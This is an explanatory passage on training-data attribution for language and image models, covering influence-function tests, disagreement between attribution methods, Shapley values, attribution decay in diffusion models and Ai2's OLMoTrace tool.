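A high score on this test doesn't guarantee a good list of sources. A random half of the corpus still contains about half of the pages on the Space Needle, so the test doesn't specifically remove the pages that a display would name. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Datamodels* that predictions fitted to random subsets of one size were better for some kinds of removal and worse for others. A rank correlation also ignores the size of an effect, so it can be high even if no removal would change an answer.

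Adding up scores also treats the documents as independent. *GRASP* (2026) points out that this makes predictions brittle when a corpus contains duplicates or clusters of similar text. If only two identical pages give a date, removing either one may change nothing, but removing both erases the date. Adding up a fixed score for each page cannot predict both results.

### Cheaper tests for large models

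Even one extra pretraining run is too expensive for most researchers. Chang and colleagues therefore tested TrackStar by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved document, using the pretraining settings. They measured how much this raised the probability of the answer and averaged the change over the top ten documents.

Adding a document at the end of training differs from leaving it out from the start. If the model learned a date from a page early on, another training step on that page may change little. The test also favours gradient-based methods because, to a first approximation, the effect of one small training step on an answer is a product of the two gradients that these methods compare.

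A different kind of test takes documents known to state a fact and checks where a method ranks them. Recall at ten is the share of facts for which at least one such document appears in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first such document, so it is 1 if a supporting document always comes first and 0.5 if the first one is always in second place. Both measures test whether the top-ranked documents corroborate the fact, so a method scores lower if it correctly finds that a model learned an answer from text that doesn't state it.

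Results also depend heavily on how many documents the method must search. Chang and colleagues tried the gradient method from *TRAK* on lists with 300 wrong candidates per fact, and it reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. When they had it search 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

### Removing a property and looking for it

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published the first systematic test to combine retraining with retrieval on pretraining data. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and removed the sentences containing it from the corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. For the influence tests, they kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences were probably why the first model answered those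 questions correctly, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

The models used the design of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Common Corpus supported few of the test facts, so the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on a sample of five million sentences plus the relevant sentences for each fact.

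Each test item paired a right sentence with a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the right version than the wrong one. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the target property, for the best influence method on the largest models. For facts, the target property was naming both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland.

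| Property | Best influence method | BM25 keyword ranking |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers ("There are few cars") | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% | about equal |
| Negative polarity words ("not … anymore") | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

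Even 26 percent is far above chance, because the sentences about any one fact were a tiny part of the sample. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

For the Wikipedia model, only 19 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named both of the fact's entities, while 66 percent named just one. A sentence about Paris that never mentions France may still make the model more likely to answer "Paris" when asked for a capital. Other high-ranking text was less useful. About 22 percent of the sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

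The precision figures for facts probably understate somewhat how well the methods did. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, the filter also removed sentences that named only one of the two entities, but the scoring did not count these as hits. So some of the "misses" were sentences that the filtered model was not trained on.

A more basic problem is that removing the supporting sentences cut accuracy only from 18.8 to 15.1 percent on Common Corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on Wikipedia. These figures cover only facts whose entities appeared together at least ten times in the corpus, 601 for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. The full Wikipedia model answered about 660 facts correctly. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong, but its total fell by only about 103, so it must have answered about 158 correctly that the full model had got wrong. On Common Corpus, the filtered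 model lost 52 facts and gained about 30.

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answer options. A model that has learned less about Warsaw is less likely to choose it wrongly in questions about other capitals, so it can correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Some of the losses may also be incidental. The researchers trained each model only once, with the documents in a different order each time, so they couldn't measure how many answers would have changed by chance.

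Filtering made a much clearer difference in the grammar tests. For the largest model, it cut accuracy on negative polarity words from 86 to 54 percent, where guessing gives 50. Among the sentences K-FAC ranked highly, many that lacked the exact pattern were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such indirect evidence on 15 grammatical patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the most influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random ones.

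These models are tiny by current standards. Larger ones may learn from more abstract similarities, which could change the proportions. Ranking by difference also requires knowing which answer is right, and a user checking an answer doesn't know that. For facts, though, ranking by influence on the right answer alone gave similar results.

### Why influential text often does not state the fact

Chang and colleagues found the same mismatch in an 8-billion-parameter model, using 5,415 facts and the model's entire pretraining corpus. An automatic checker judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact.

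| Ranking method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the answer's probability after one more training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without its curvature correction | 39.3% | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| The same, also without scaling gradients to equal length | 1.5% | 0.003 | 0.04% |

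BM25 was much more likely to find a passage that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model two and a half times as much. The extra-step test favours gradient methods, so the second result is weaker evidence for TrackStar than it appears. Still, when the researchers searched Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for the sentences TrackStar chose.

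A document can influence an answer without stating it, because a model's predictions depend on many patterns in its training data, including how common an answer is in general. If a user asks what language someone spoke and the model knows little about that person, any training text that makes "English" a more common answer raises the probability of that answer. About 62 percent of TrackStar's highest-ranked passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

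Some influential passages let the model infer the answer. For a question about the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages supported a guess based on a name. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. A reader would probably think the search system had retrieved that passage by mistake, but it may well show how the model reached its answer.

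A document that states the fact can also rank low because the model already knows the fact well. The model predicts such a document easily, so the document's gradient is small, even if the document helped teach the model that fact. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason fewer of the top passages stated the fact when it was very common in the corpus.

But some results are noise. The top-ranked passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit was a blurb for a podcast about games and comics. Long or repetitive passages can build up a high score from many slightly relevant words. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher for larger models and later in training, so it may rank them higher still for today's much larger models.

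BM25's advantage depends on the question and the document sharing words. The planted errors in *DATE-LM*, such as the Canadian caciocavallo, reduce this overlap by replacing the right name with a wrong one. With these errors, BM25 put on average only 24 to 31 percent of the relevant documents in its top 50, depending on the model, while gradient similarity put 49 to 63 percent there. But for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, comparing the model's internal representations of the texts worked about as well as gradient similarity (62.5 percent against 62.6) without requiring gradients.

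In another *DATE-LM* test, attribution methods had to find a small set of unsafe examples (fewer than 100) among 10,000 harmless conversations. Their performance fell sharply when the harmless set also contained polite refusals of dangerous requests. On a scale where 1 is perfect, EK-FAC's score dropped from 0.61 to 0.33 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, while the score of WildGuard, an ordinary safety classifier, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). The attribution methods had flagged refusals that resembled the unsafe examples in wording but not in content. A source display might similarly fail to distinguish a page that makes a false claim from one that debunks it.

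### When deleting influential examples changes little

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and got poor results on most of them. They gave three reasons. The approximations to the inverse Hessian are inaccurate for such large models, and fine-tuning may stop before the loss has settled. More fundamentally, a change in the parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in what the model does.

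If the approximations are the main problem, better ones should help. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* noted that influence estimates match the results of actual retraining well for linear models but often poorly for neural networks. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) examined which errors in approximating the curvature matter most, and found that K-FAC and EK-FAC have lower error than leaving the curvature out. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also tries to improve attribution by improving the approximation.

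The strongest support for this reply comes from the correction for AdamW that Deng and colleagues published in May 2026. For GPT-2 during further training on Wikipedia text, scores from the uncorrected formula had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.48 with the true effects, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for the corrected formula. Much of the apparent failure came from a mismatch between the formula and the way the model had been trained.

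The correction worked less well when training took larger steps. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. Errors also built up over the steps that followed a document, which is a problem for pretraining runs with hundreds of thousands of steps. The researchers measured the true effects in a narrow experiment. They dropped an example from a single step and replayed the rest of training exactly as before, so random variation between runs could not obscure the effect.

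Better estimates may still not give users what they expect from a source. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. One was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. They deleted the most "helpful" or most "harmful" 2.5 percent of the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. After each change, they retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with the data in the same order.

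Deleting influential examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting them had strong effects. The models declined more often when the researchers replaced answers with refusals, and less often when they replaced refusals with attempts to answer. Rewriting influential examples also worked much better than rewriting random ones.

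The pattern was similar for refusals of dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a standard safety test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.84. Deleting the training examples that supposedly helped most lowered the score to 0.83, and deleting random examples lowered it to 0.81. Rewriting those supposedly helpful examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.42, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63.

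So the scores had found examples closely related to the behaviour, but the model did not need them to learn it. A rewritten example teaches the model something new, so its effect shows that changing that example is a good way to teach the behaviour, but not that the original text had caused it. A reader told that "this document shaped the answer" will probably think the answer would have been different without it, and the deletion results do not support that.

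Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report similar results for several habits of OLMo models, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used many attribution methods to find the responsible fine-tuning data, but retraining without the flagged data often had very little effect. This isn't settled, because a commenter on the post reported that a quick replication suggested that removing bold formatting from the right data does help.

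Deletion can also work well. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples contained flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. This made the models behave worse in unrelated conversations too. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every setting. Deletion probably worked better here because the behaviour came from one identifiable part of a small dataset. A model could have learned an everyday fact or a common writing habit from many sources, and may have done so before fine-tuning began.

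Kowal and colleagues also warn that scores for a single answer tend to favour text with similar wording. They get better results by measuring influence on a concept inside the model, such as "evil", instead of on one piece of text. A source display has to explain a single answer, so it would be subject to this bias towards similar wording.

### Different methods give different lists

A company's choice of attribution method would matter less if the methods usually agreed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

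Methods that used different kinds of information mostly ranked documents differently. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text embeddings. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it passed 65 percent only when one method used shared words and the other used text embeddings.

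For a user who sees five sources, the overlap in the top five matters most. Schoenegger and Roth looked for the documents on which two methods agreed most. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a fact-tracing dataset, the top five lists from raw gradients and a BM25-based method shared at most one document, while those from raw gradients and text embeddings shared up to four. These are the best cases, so typical lists would overlap less.

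The methods measure different things, so low agreement doesn't mean that every method is wrong, but it does let a provider choose among conflicting results. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make about influence, even after other methods had contradicted it. For instance, a company that wanted its answers to look well founded could use keyword matching, which tends to find pages that state the answer. A company that wanted to play down its use of a newspaper's archive could try several gradient methods and publish the results of the one that ranked the archive lowest.

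The company wouldn't have to falsify anything. It could defend its choice of method with published research, because no method does best on every test. It could also change the results by adjusting small settings. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, scaling the gradients to equal length raised the share of facts with a supporting passage from 1.5 to 39.3 percent. Users can't detect such choices from the list they see. A provider could reduce suspicion by fixing its method in advance and publishing the results of removal tests, but outsiders would need access to the model and its training data to check those results.

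### What a reader could infer from five sources

Suppose a chatbot answers that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair and lists the five most influential training documents. If its list resembled those from Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model, about one of the five would mention both the tower and the fair. Three would mention only one of the two, and might be articles about other Seattle buildings or lists of world's fairs. A larger model would probably do better, but its lists would still include some irrelevant documents.

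The reader could reasonably conclude that the listed documents are related to how the model produces this answer, but not that the answer would have been different without them or that documents missing from the list mattered less. A different method might have listed five other documents.

The list could still help readers judge the answer if they check whether any document states it. In Chang and colleagues' tests, TrackStar's top ten passages included a supporting one for 51.5 percent of the true answers and for 28.5 percent of 1,592 wrong answers that the model had given. As a rough estimate, a user who accepted an answer only when one of the ten passages stated it would therefore have a reliance gap of about 23 percentage points.

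This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different sets of questions. The true answers include some that the model failed to give, and the questions it got wrong were probably harder. But many of the answers marked wrong that had a supporting passage were actually right, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. A user who followed the rule would also reject nearly half of all true answers. BM25, a simple keyword search, finds a supporting passage for far more of the true answers, but Chang and colleagues did not run it on the wrong ones, so it is unclear whether it would widen the gap.

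## When no single source is responsible

When many documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may barely change the answer. A source display based on this leave-one-out effect could then have no single source to show, even if the effect were measured perfectly.

### Dividing credit among a thousand documents

Suppose 1,000 documents give the date of the Space Needle, and a model learns the date if its training data contains at least ten of them. Removing one leaves 999, so each document's leave-one-out effect is zero. The model would still learn the date with any 990 of them removed, but not with all 1,000 removed, so the documents are together the whole cause even though no single one is necessary.

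The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, gives a different number. Imagine adding the documents to the training data one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with the change it makes on arrival. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^\pi)\big]$$

Here *B*ᵢ is the set of documents that come before document *i* in the order π. The function *v* scores the model trained on a set of documents. In this example, the score is 1 if the model gives the date stated in the documents and 0 if it doesn't. In every order, the tenth document raises *v* from 0 to 1, and the other 999 don't change it. Each document comes tenth in 1/1,000 of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/1,000.

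*Data Shapley* (2019) proposed this rule for valuing training data because leave-one-out does not meet its conditions for a fair division. Calculating the values exactly would require training models on a huge number of subsets of the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring the data during a single training run, and the most efficient version of its method adds negligible time. Computing time may therefore not be the main obstacle to showing users these values.

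It is harder to say how a user could use either number. A score of zero is accurate, because the answer would stay the same without that page, but a list of zeros might suggest that the training data had nothing to do with the answer. A share of 1/1,000 avoids that mistake but gives the reader no reason to open one page rather than another. Neither number measures whether the date is right, since the scores would be the same if all 1,000 pages gave the same wrong date.

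A reader would learn more from knowing how many pages established the date independently. Shapley values can hide this number because they count each copy as a contributor. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that if someone duplicates a dataset, the original and the copy split the value evenly. If 900 of the 1,000 pages were copies of one travel blog's article, that article would receive 90 percent of the credit, though it is only one piece of evidence.

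Redundancy also affects pages in a model's input, where testing by deletion is easy. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied long documents that can state the same fact in several places, such as a chart and a paragraph. For 41 to 56 percent of the items in one analysis, hiding one statement of the fact suggested that the model had not needed the fact, but hiding every statement of it changed the answer.

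### Deleting a source exactly

The example of the 1,000 pages assumes that ten are enough. To find out how much single sources matter in practice, researchers have to remove them one by one and normally retrain the model each time. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found a way to avoid this retraining for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step.

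The researchers built each generator as an ensemble, a set of separate diffusion models whose predictions are averaged at every step. Each member was trained on a different selection of the training images. To delete an image, the researchers switch off every member that was trained on it. This removes the image's influence completely because the remaining members were not trained on the image, whereas an influence function only estimates the effect of removal.

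The difficulty is deleting one source without also deleting others. An ensemble of four members has six possible pairs, so six sources can each train a different pair. If source A trained members 1 and 2, deleting it leaves members 3 and 4. Every other source trained at least one of these, because only A trained both 1 and 2. The same reasoning works for larger ensembles if every source trains the same number of members and no two sources train the same set.

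Each added member nearly doubles the number of sources an ensemble can handle, so the number of members has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of sources. The ensembles in an earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), had 22 or 24 members. With 22 members and 11 per source, there are 705,432 possible sets, so the ensemble can handle that many sources.

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford deleted every source in turn and regenerated the image from the same starting noise. They call the largest resulting change the counterfactual radius:

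$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i \, d(y,\, y_{-i})$$

Here *y* is the original image, *y*₋ᵢ is the image generated without source *i*, and *d* is the distance between them. The radius is large if at least one source mattered a great deal and small if no single source did.

### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and artworks. They generated 25 to 100 images from each ensemble. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, an effect they call attribution decay.

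The decline roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in training images shrank the radius by about the same factor. When the researchers measured distance pixel by pixel, the size of the training set accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the average radius on a logarithmic scale (*R*² = 0.85). When they used a neural network to compare what the images depicted, the fit was looser (*R*² = 0.59).

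A source was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, every photograph of one person in six, and every work by one artist in two. For all three kinds of source, the radius was smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest. One ensemble, trained on 1,336 artworks, produced an image that most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Deleting all of Campin's work changed the image considerably. Another, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced an image that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, and deleting all of Jones's work left it largely unchanged. The result for artists is the least certain because it compares only two ensembles.

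To test whether the decline occurred only because one image is a smaller share of a larger training set, the researchers divided the digits into 96 random groups and deleted one group at a time. Each deletion removed about 1 percent of the data regardless of the total, but the radius still shrank as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also shrank in models that generate images from text prompts, and when every model was trained on each image the same number of times.

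The ensemble design might also have produced some of the decline. If each source trains half the members, deleting any source switches off half the ensemble, which could alter an image even if the source was irrelevant. Members trained on more data may agree more closely, so switching half of them off would matter less. The best evidence against this explanation comes from full retraining. Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, covering every possible deletion from sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, and the radius again fell significantly, but these sets cover only the low end of the range.

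Some images did not depend on any single source. In an ensemble that produced digits in pure black and white, 14 of 3,731 generated images (about 0.4 percent) had a radius of exactly zero, so no deletion changed any pixel. For other images, "unattributable" means that the largest change was small, and there is no natural threshold for how small it has to be.

The researchers also tested the common practice of crediting whichever training image looks most similar to the output. They deleted the credited image and generated the output again. If the new output still looked most like the deleted image, that image could not have been the reason for the resemblance. To correct for chance, they repeated the test after deleting a random image. As a made-up example, if the match persists 60 percent of the time after deleting the credited image and 80 percent after deleting a random one, the false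 attribution rate is 60/80, or 75 percent. The rate rose with the size of the training set, almost without interruption within a single collection of images.

These results are averages, and a large model can still copy training images. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which commercial-scale generators trained on around a billion images produced near-identical copies of training images about once in a million outputs. A memorised image can have an identifiable source even if almost nothing else the model generates does. Dai and Gifford's largest training set was about 6,000 times smaller than a billion images, so applying the power law to commercial models is an extrapolation.

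Dai and Gifford deleted one source at a time and did not study combinations. They stress that their findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups. They also raise the possibility that a company could defend itself against a copyright claim by arguing that an output cannot be attributed to any single source, but this defence is limited because the output might still be attributable to a group.

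### Does the same happen with text?

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the features a model learns are repeated throughout its training data. Because this redundancy comes from the data rather than the type of model, they expect the same effect in other models. If they are right, removing duplicates from the training data might make outputs easier to attribute. But they tested only image generators, and MIT's account of the work, *When AI art has no author* (2026), says it is an open question whether the effect occurs in large language models.

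Experiments on text support parts of the conjecture. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models had memorised, meaning that they could produce the second half exactly when given the first. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40 percent of the deleted passages.

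Every surviving passage that the researchers looked up had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. When they also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1 percent of passages survived, and these tended to be predictable sequences such as Roman numerals. So even a passage copied word for word may depend on a group of near-identical documents rather than a single source, and naming any one of them in a display would be arbitrary. This may be common, since memorised text often appears in many documents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on a small OLMo 2 model, found that software licences were especially likely to be memorised.

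*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) comes closer to measuring decay. It tested whether an outsider could tell that a document was in a model's training data from how well the model predicted the document. For a model of a given size, this became harder as the training set grew, so a typical document left less of a trace. However, the test measured how well the model predicted the document itself, not how the document affected other answers.

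Redundancy also makes influence scores less accurate. Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so that only their own documents could have been the source. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top. As the number rose, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

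Much of this failure was fixable. The usual gradient for a token with probability *p* is proportional to 1 − *p*, so words that a model already predicts well have small gradients, even if they state the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens instead of averaging over all of them. EK-FAC then found nearly all the right documents for the simpler kind of fact, but only 55 percent for a harder kind. Better scores can recover the whole set of documents behind a fact, even though no single document in the set is necessary.

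The same researchers found that a model can still learn a fact when every document labelled as stating it is removed from the training data. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million short examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. Retraining without any of the 11,522 examples labelled as stating those facts lowered accuracy on them by only 9 percentage points, from 86 percent. This resembles the small drop that Sindlinger and colleagues saw in their filtered models. When Yu and colleagues instead removed the same number of examples chosen by the improved EK-FAC, accuracy fell by 46 points, although the removed set included, on average, only 28 percent of the examples that stated each fact.

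This is partly because the high-ranking examples also taught the model what sort of answer to give. Removing them lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 14 points. So the example of the 1,000 pages may be too simple, because the pages that state a fact, even together, are not always the whole cause of an answer.

None of these experiments measured how the leave-one-out effect on a language model's answers changes as its corpus grows, so attribution decay in text remains a plausible conjecture. It is most plausible for facts and phrases that many documents repeat, and least plausible for facts that appear in only one or two.

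### Facts and procedures

How widely influence is spread also depends on the question. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematics in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they wrote 40 factual questions and 40 that required reasoning, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line. They then used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each response.

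The researchers searched the top 500 documents for the answer to each question:

| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower factual figure to the more obscure questions it was asked, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps of the solution in documents in the sample that had not ranked highly, so missing answers do not fully explain the low figures for reasoning.

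For reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. Text or code that explained how to find a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had little overlap in their influential documents.

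Individual documents generally had less influence on reasoning than on facts, after adjusting for how much information each response contained. But influence on reasoning wasn't necessarily spread more evenly, since for the larger model the top documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total than they did for facts. This may be because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, so the credit for a fact is divided among many documents. The researchers caution that the difference may instead be noise, because the top document for the most extreme question was unrelated to that question.

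The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may have missed documents that mattered more. The rankings are also estimates, and Ruis and colleagues did not check them by repeating pretraining. Even so, a list of pages seems a poor fit for reasoning questions. A user who asks for (7 − 4) × 7 gains little from seeing someone else's arithmetic and could check the result faster with a calculator.

### Attribution to groups of sources

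If no single page is responsible, a display could name a type of source, such as encyclopedias. Researchers have to measure the effect of such a group by removing the whole group. Adding up the scores of individual pages is unreliable, because the leave-one-out effects of the 1,000 pages add up to zero.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, approximate this for image generators without full retraining. For each group, they briefly train a copy of the finished model to behave as though that group had been absent from the training data, while keeping its behaviour on the other groups the same. To attribute an image, they compare the original model with each altered copy, using a standard estimate of how probable the image is under each model. The group whose removal lowers this estimate most gets the most credit.

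In a test with ten classes of small photographs, such as ships and dogs, GUDA identified the same top class as full retraining for 72.7 percent of images. Visual similarity matched retraining for 66.2 percent, and adding up TRAK's scores for individual images matched it for 11.8 percent, close to guessing. GUDA took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining. On 16 artistic styles, which are harder to separate, it matched retraining's top style for 45.6 percent of images.

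The rankings were much less reliable below the top place. Their rank correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.27 for classes and 0.24 for styles. Based on these results, a display might name one leading group but could not credibly report that an answer came 60 percent from encyclopedias and 30 percent from news. Murata and colleagues also required every image to belong to exactly one group. Text would often break this rule, for example when a newspaper quotes an encyclopedia.

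A group label is more accurate than a list of pages when removing the whole group would change the answer but removing any one page would not. This is the case only if the group contains most of the text the model could have learned the answer from. If encyclopedias, newspapers and travel sites all give the date of the Space Needle, removing the encyclopedias would not change the answer, and "Many kinds of sources in the training data give this date" would be a more accurate label than "mostly encyclopedias". For a rare fact or a passage copied from one document, naming the page is better because the reader can open it.

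An operator could produce a label with less computation by counting where the highest-ranked documents come from. Ruis and colleagues did this and found that Wikipedia and trivia were among the most influential sources for factual questions, while mathematics, code and the question-and-answer site StackExchange were prominent for reasoning. Such counts don't show what would have happened if the model had trained without Wikipedia.

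Even an accurate group label may do little to narrow the reliance gap. Ruis and colleagues chose their factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and their finding about Wikipedia and trivia covers the whole set. A label such as "mostly encyclopedias" could therefore appear beside both right and wrong answers, making them all look more trustworthy without giving the reader a page to check.

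## Matching an answer's words against the training text

A source display can search the training data for the answer's own words instead of estimating each document's influence. The search takes seconds and gives the reader documents to open. The main example is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) added to its public chat site, the Ai2 Playground, in April 2025. When a user presses a button under an answer, the site highlights phrases that occur word for word in the model's training data and lists documents that contain them.

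### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace works in five steps. It first finds every stretch of the answer, called a span, that occurs verbatim in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A span cannot run past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word.

The second step discards most of the spans, because nearly every answer contains stock phrases that match a huge number of documents. The program multiplies the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data and keeps the spans with the lowest products. For example, three tokens that each make up 1 percent of the text give a product of one in a million. Two tokens that each make up 0.001 percent give one in ten billion, so the shorter span ranks higher. The program keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 spans for an answer of 458 tokens.

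Third, it fetches up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more. Fourth, it merges overlapping spans into one highlight and combines snippets that come from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the whole answer as the query, and marks each as high, medium or low relevance.

### How one lookup finds the longest match

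The first step would be hopelessly slow if the program had to read through the training data for every answer. Ai2's search engine, infini-gram, avoids this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. If the training data consisted only of the sentence "the tower was built for the fair", the sorted list would look like this:

| Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
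|---|---|
| 4 | built for the fair |
| 7 | fair |
| 5 | for the fair |
| 6 | the fair |
| 1 | the tower was built for the fair |
| 2 | tower was built for the fair |
| 3 | was built for the fair |

Suppose a model answers "the tower was designed for tourists". The program looks up the whole answer in the sorted list. The answer isn't there, but it would belong between the entries for words 1 and 2, so the program compares it with those two. The entry for word 1 shares the answer's first three words, so "the tower was" is the longest match that starts at the beginning of the answer. No other entry can share more, because sorting puts entries with the same opening words next to each other.

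The program does the same for the text starting at each later word of the answer, running the lookups in parallel. These lookups also find "tower was", "was" and "for". The program drops the first two because they lie inside the longer match. Each lookup repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search, so doubling the corpus adds only one step. About 40 steps are enough for trillions of tokens.

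### Scale, cost and coverage

For the largest OLMo 2 assistant, OLMoTrace searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens. The index is stored on 40 terabytes of solid-state disk, and the search runs on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which need the most computation, on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use. These steps took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers that averaged 458 tokens. Most of that time is spent reading the disk, with roughly 960 reads for each token of the answer.

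Compressed gradients for the same corpus would take up about ten times as much space as a text index. The index also depends only on the data, so models trained on the same text can share it. However, in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours and 52 terabytes to index the roughly 6 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3.

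At launch, OLMoTrace covered two OLMo 2 assistants and a smaller model, OLMoE. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) extended it to the next generation of models, and Ai2 (2026) was still adding new models to the Playground in August. The tool has covered only Ai2's own models, although any company could build a similar one for its own training data.

### How relevant the documents are

Liu and colleagues asked a human expert to rate the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations. A document scored 0 if it was about a different topic, 1 if it was too broad, 2 if it was on the right topic but in a slightly different context, and 3 if it directly matched what the user probably wanted. The top-ranked documents averaged 1.90, and the top five together averaged 1.43.

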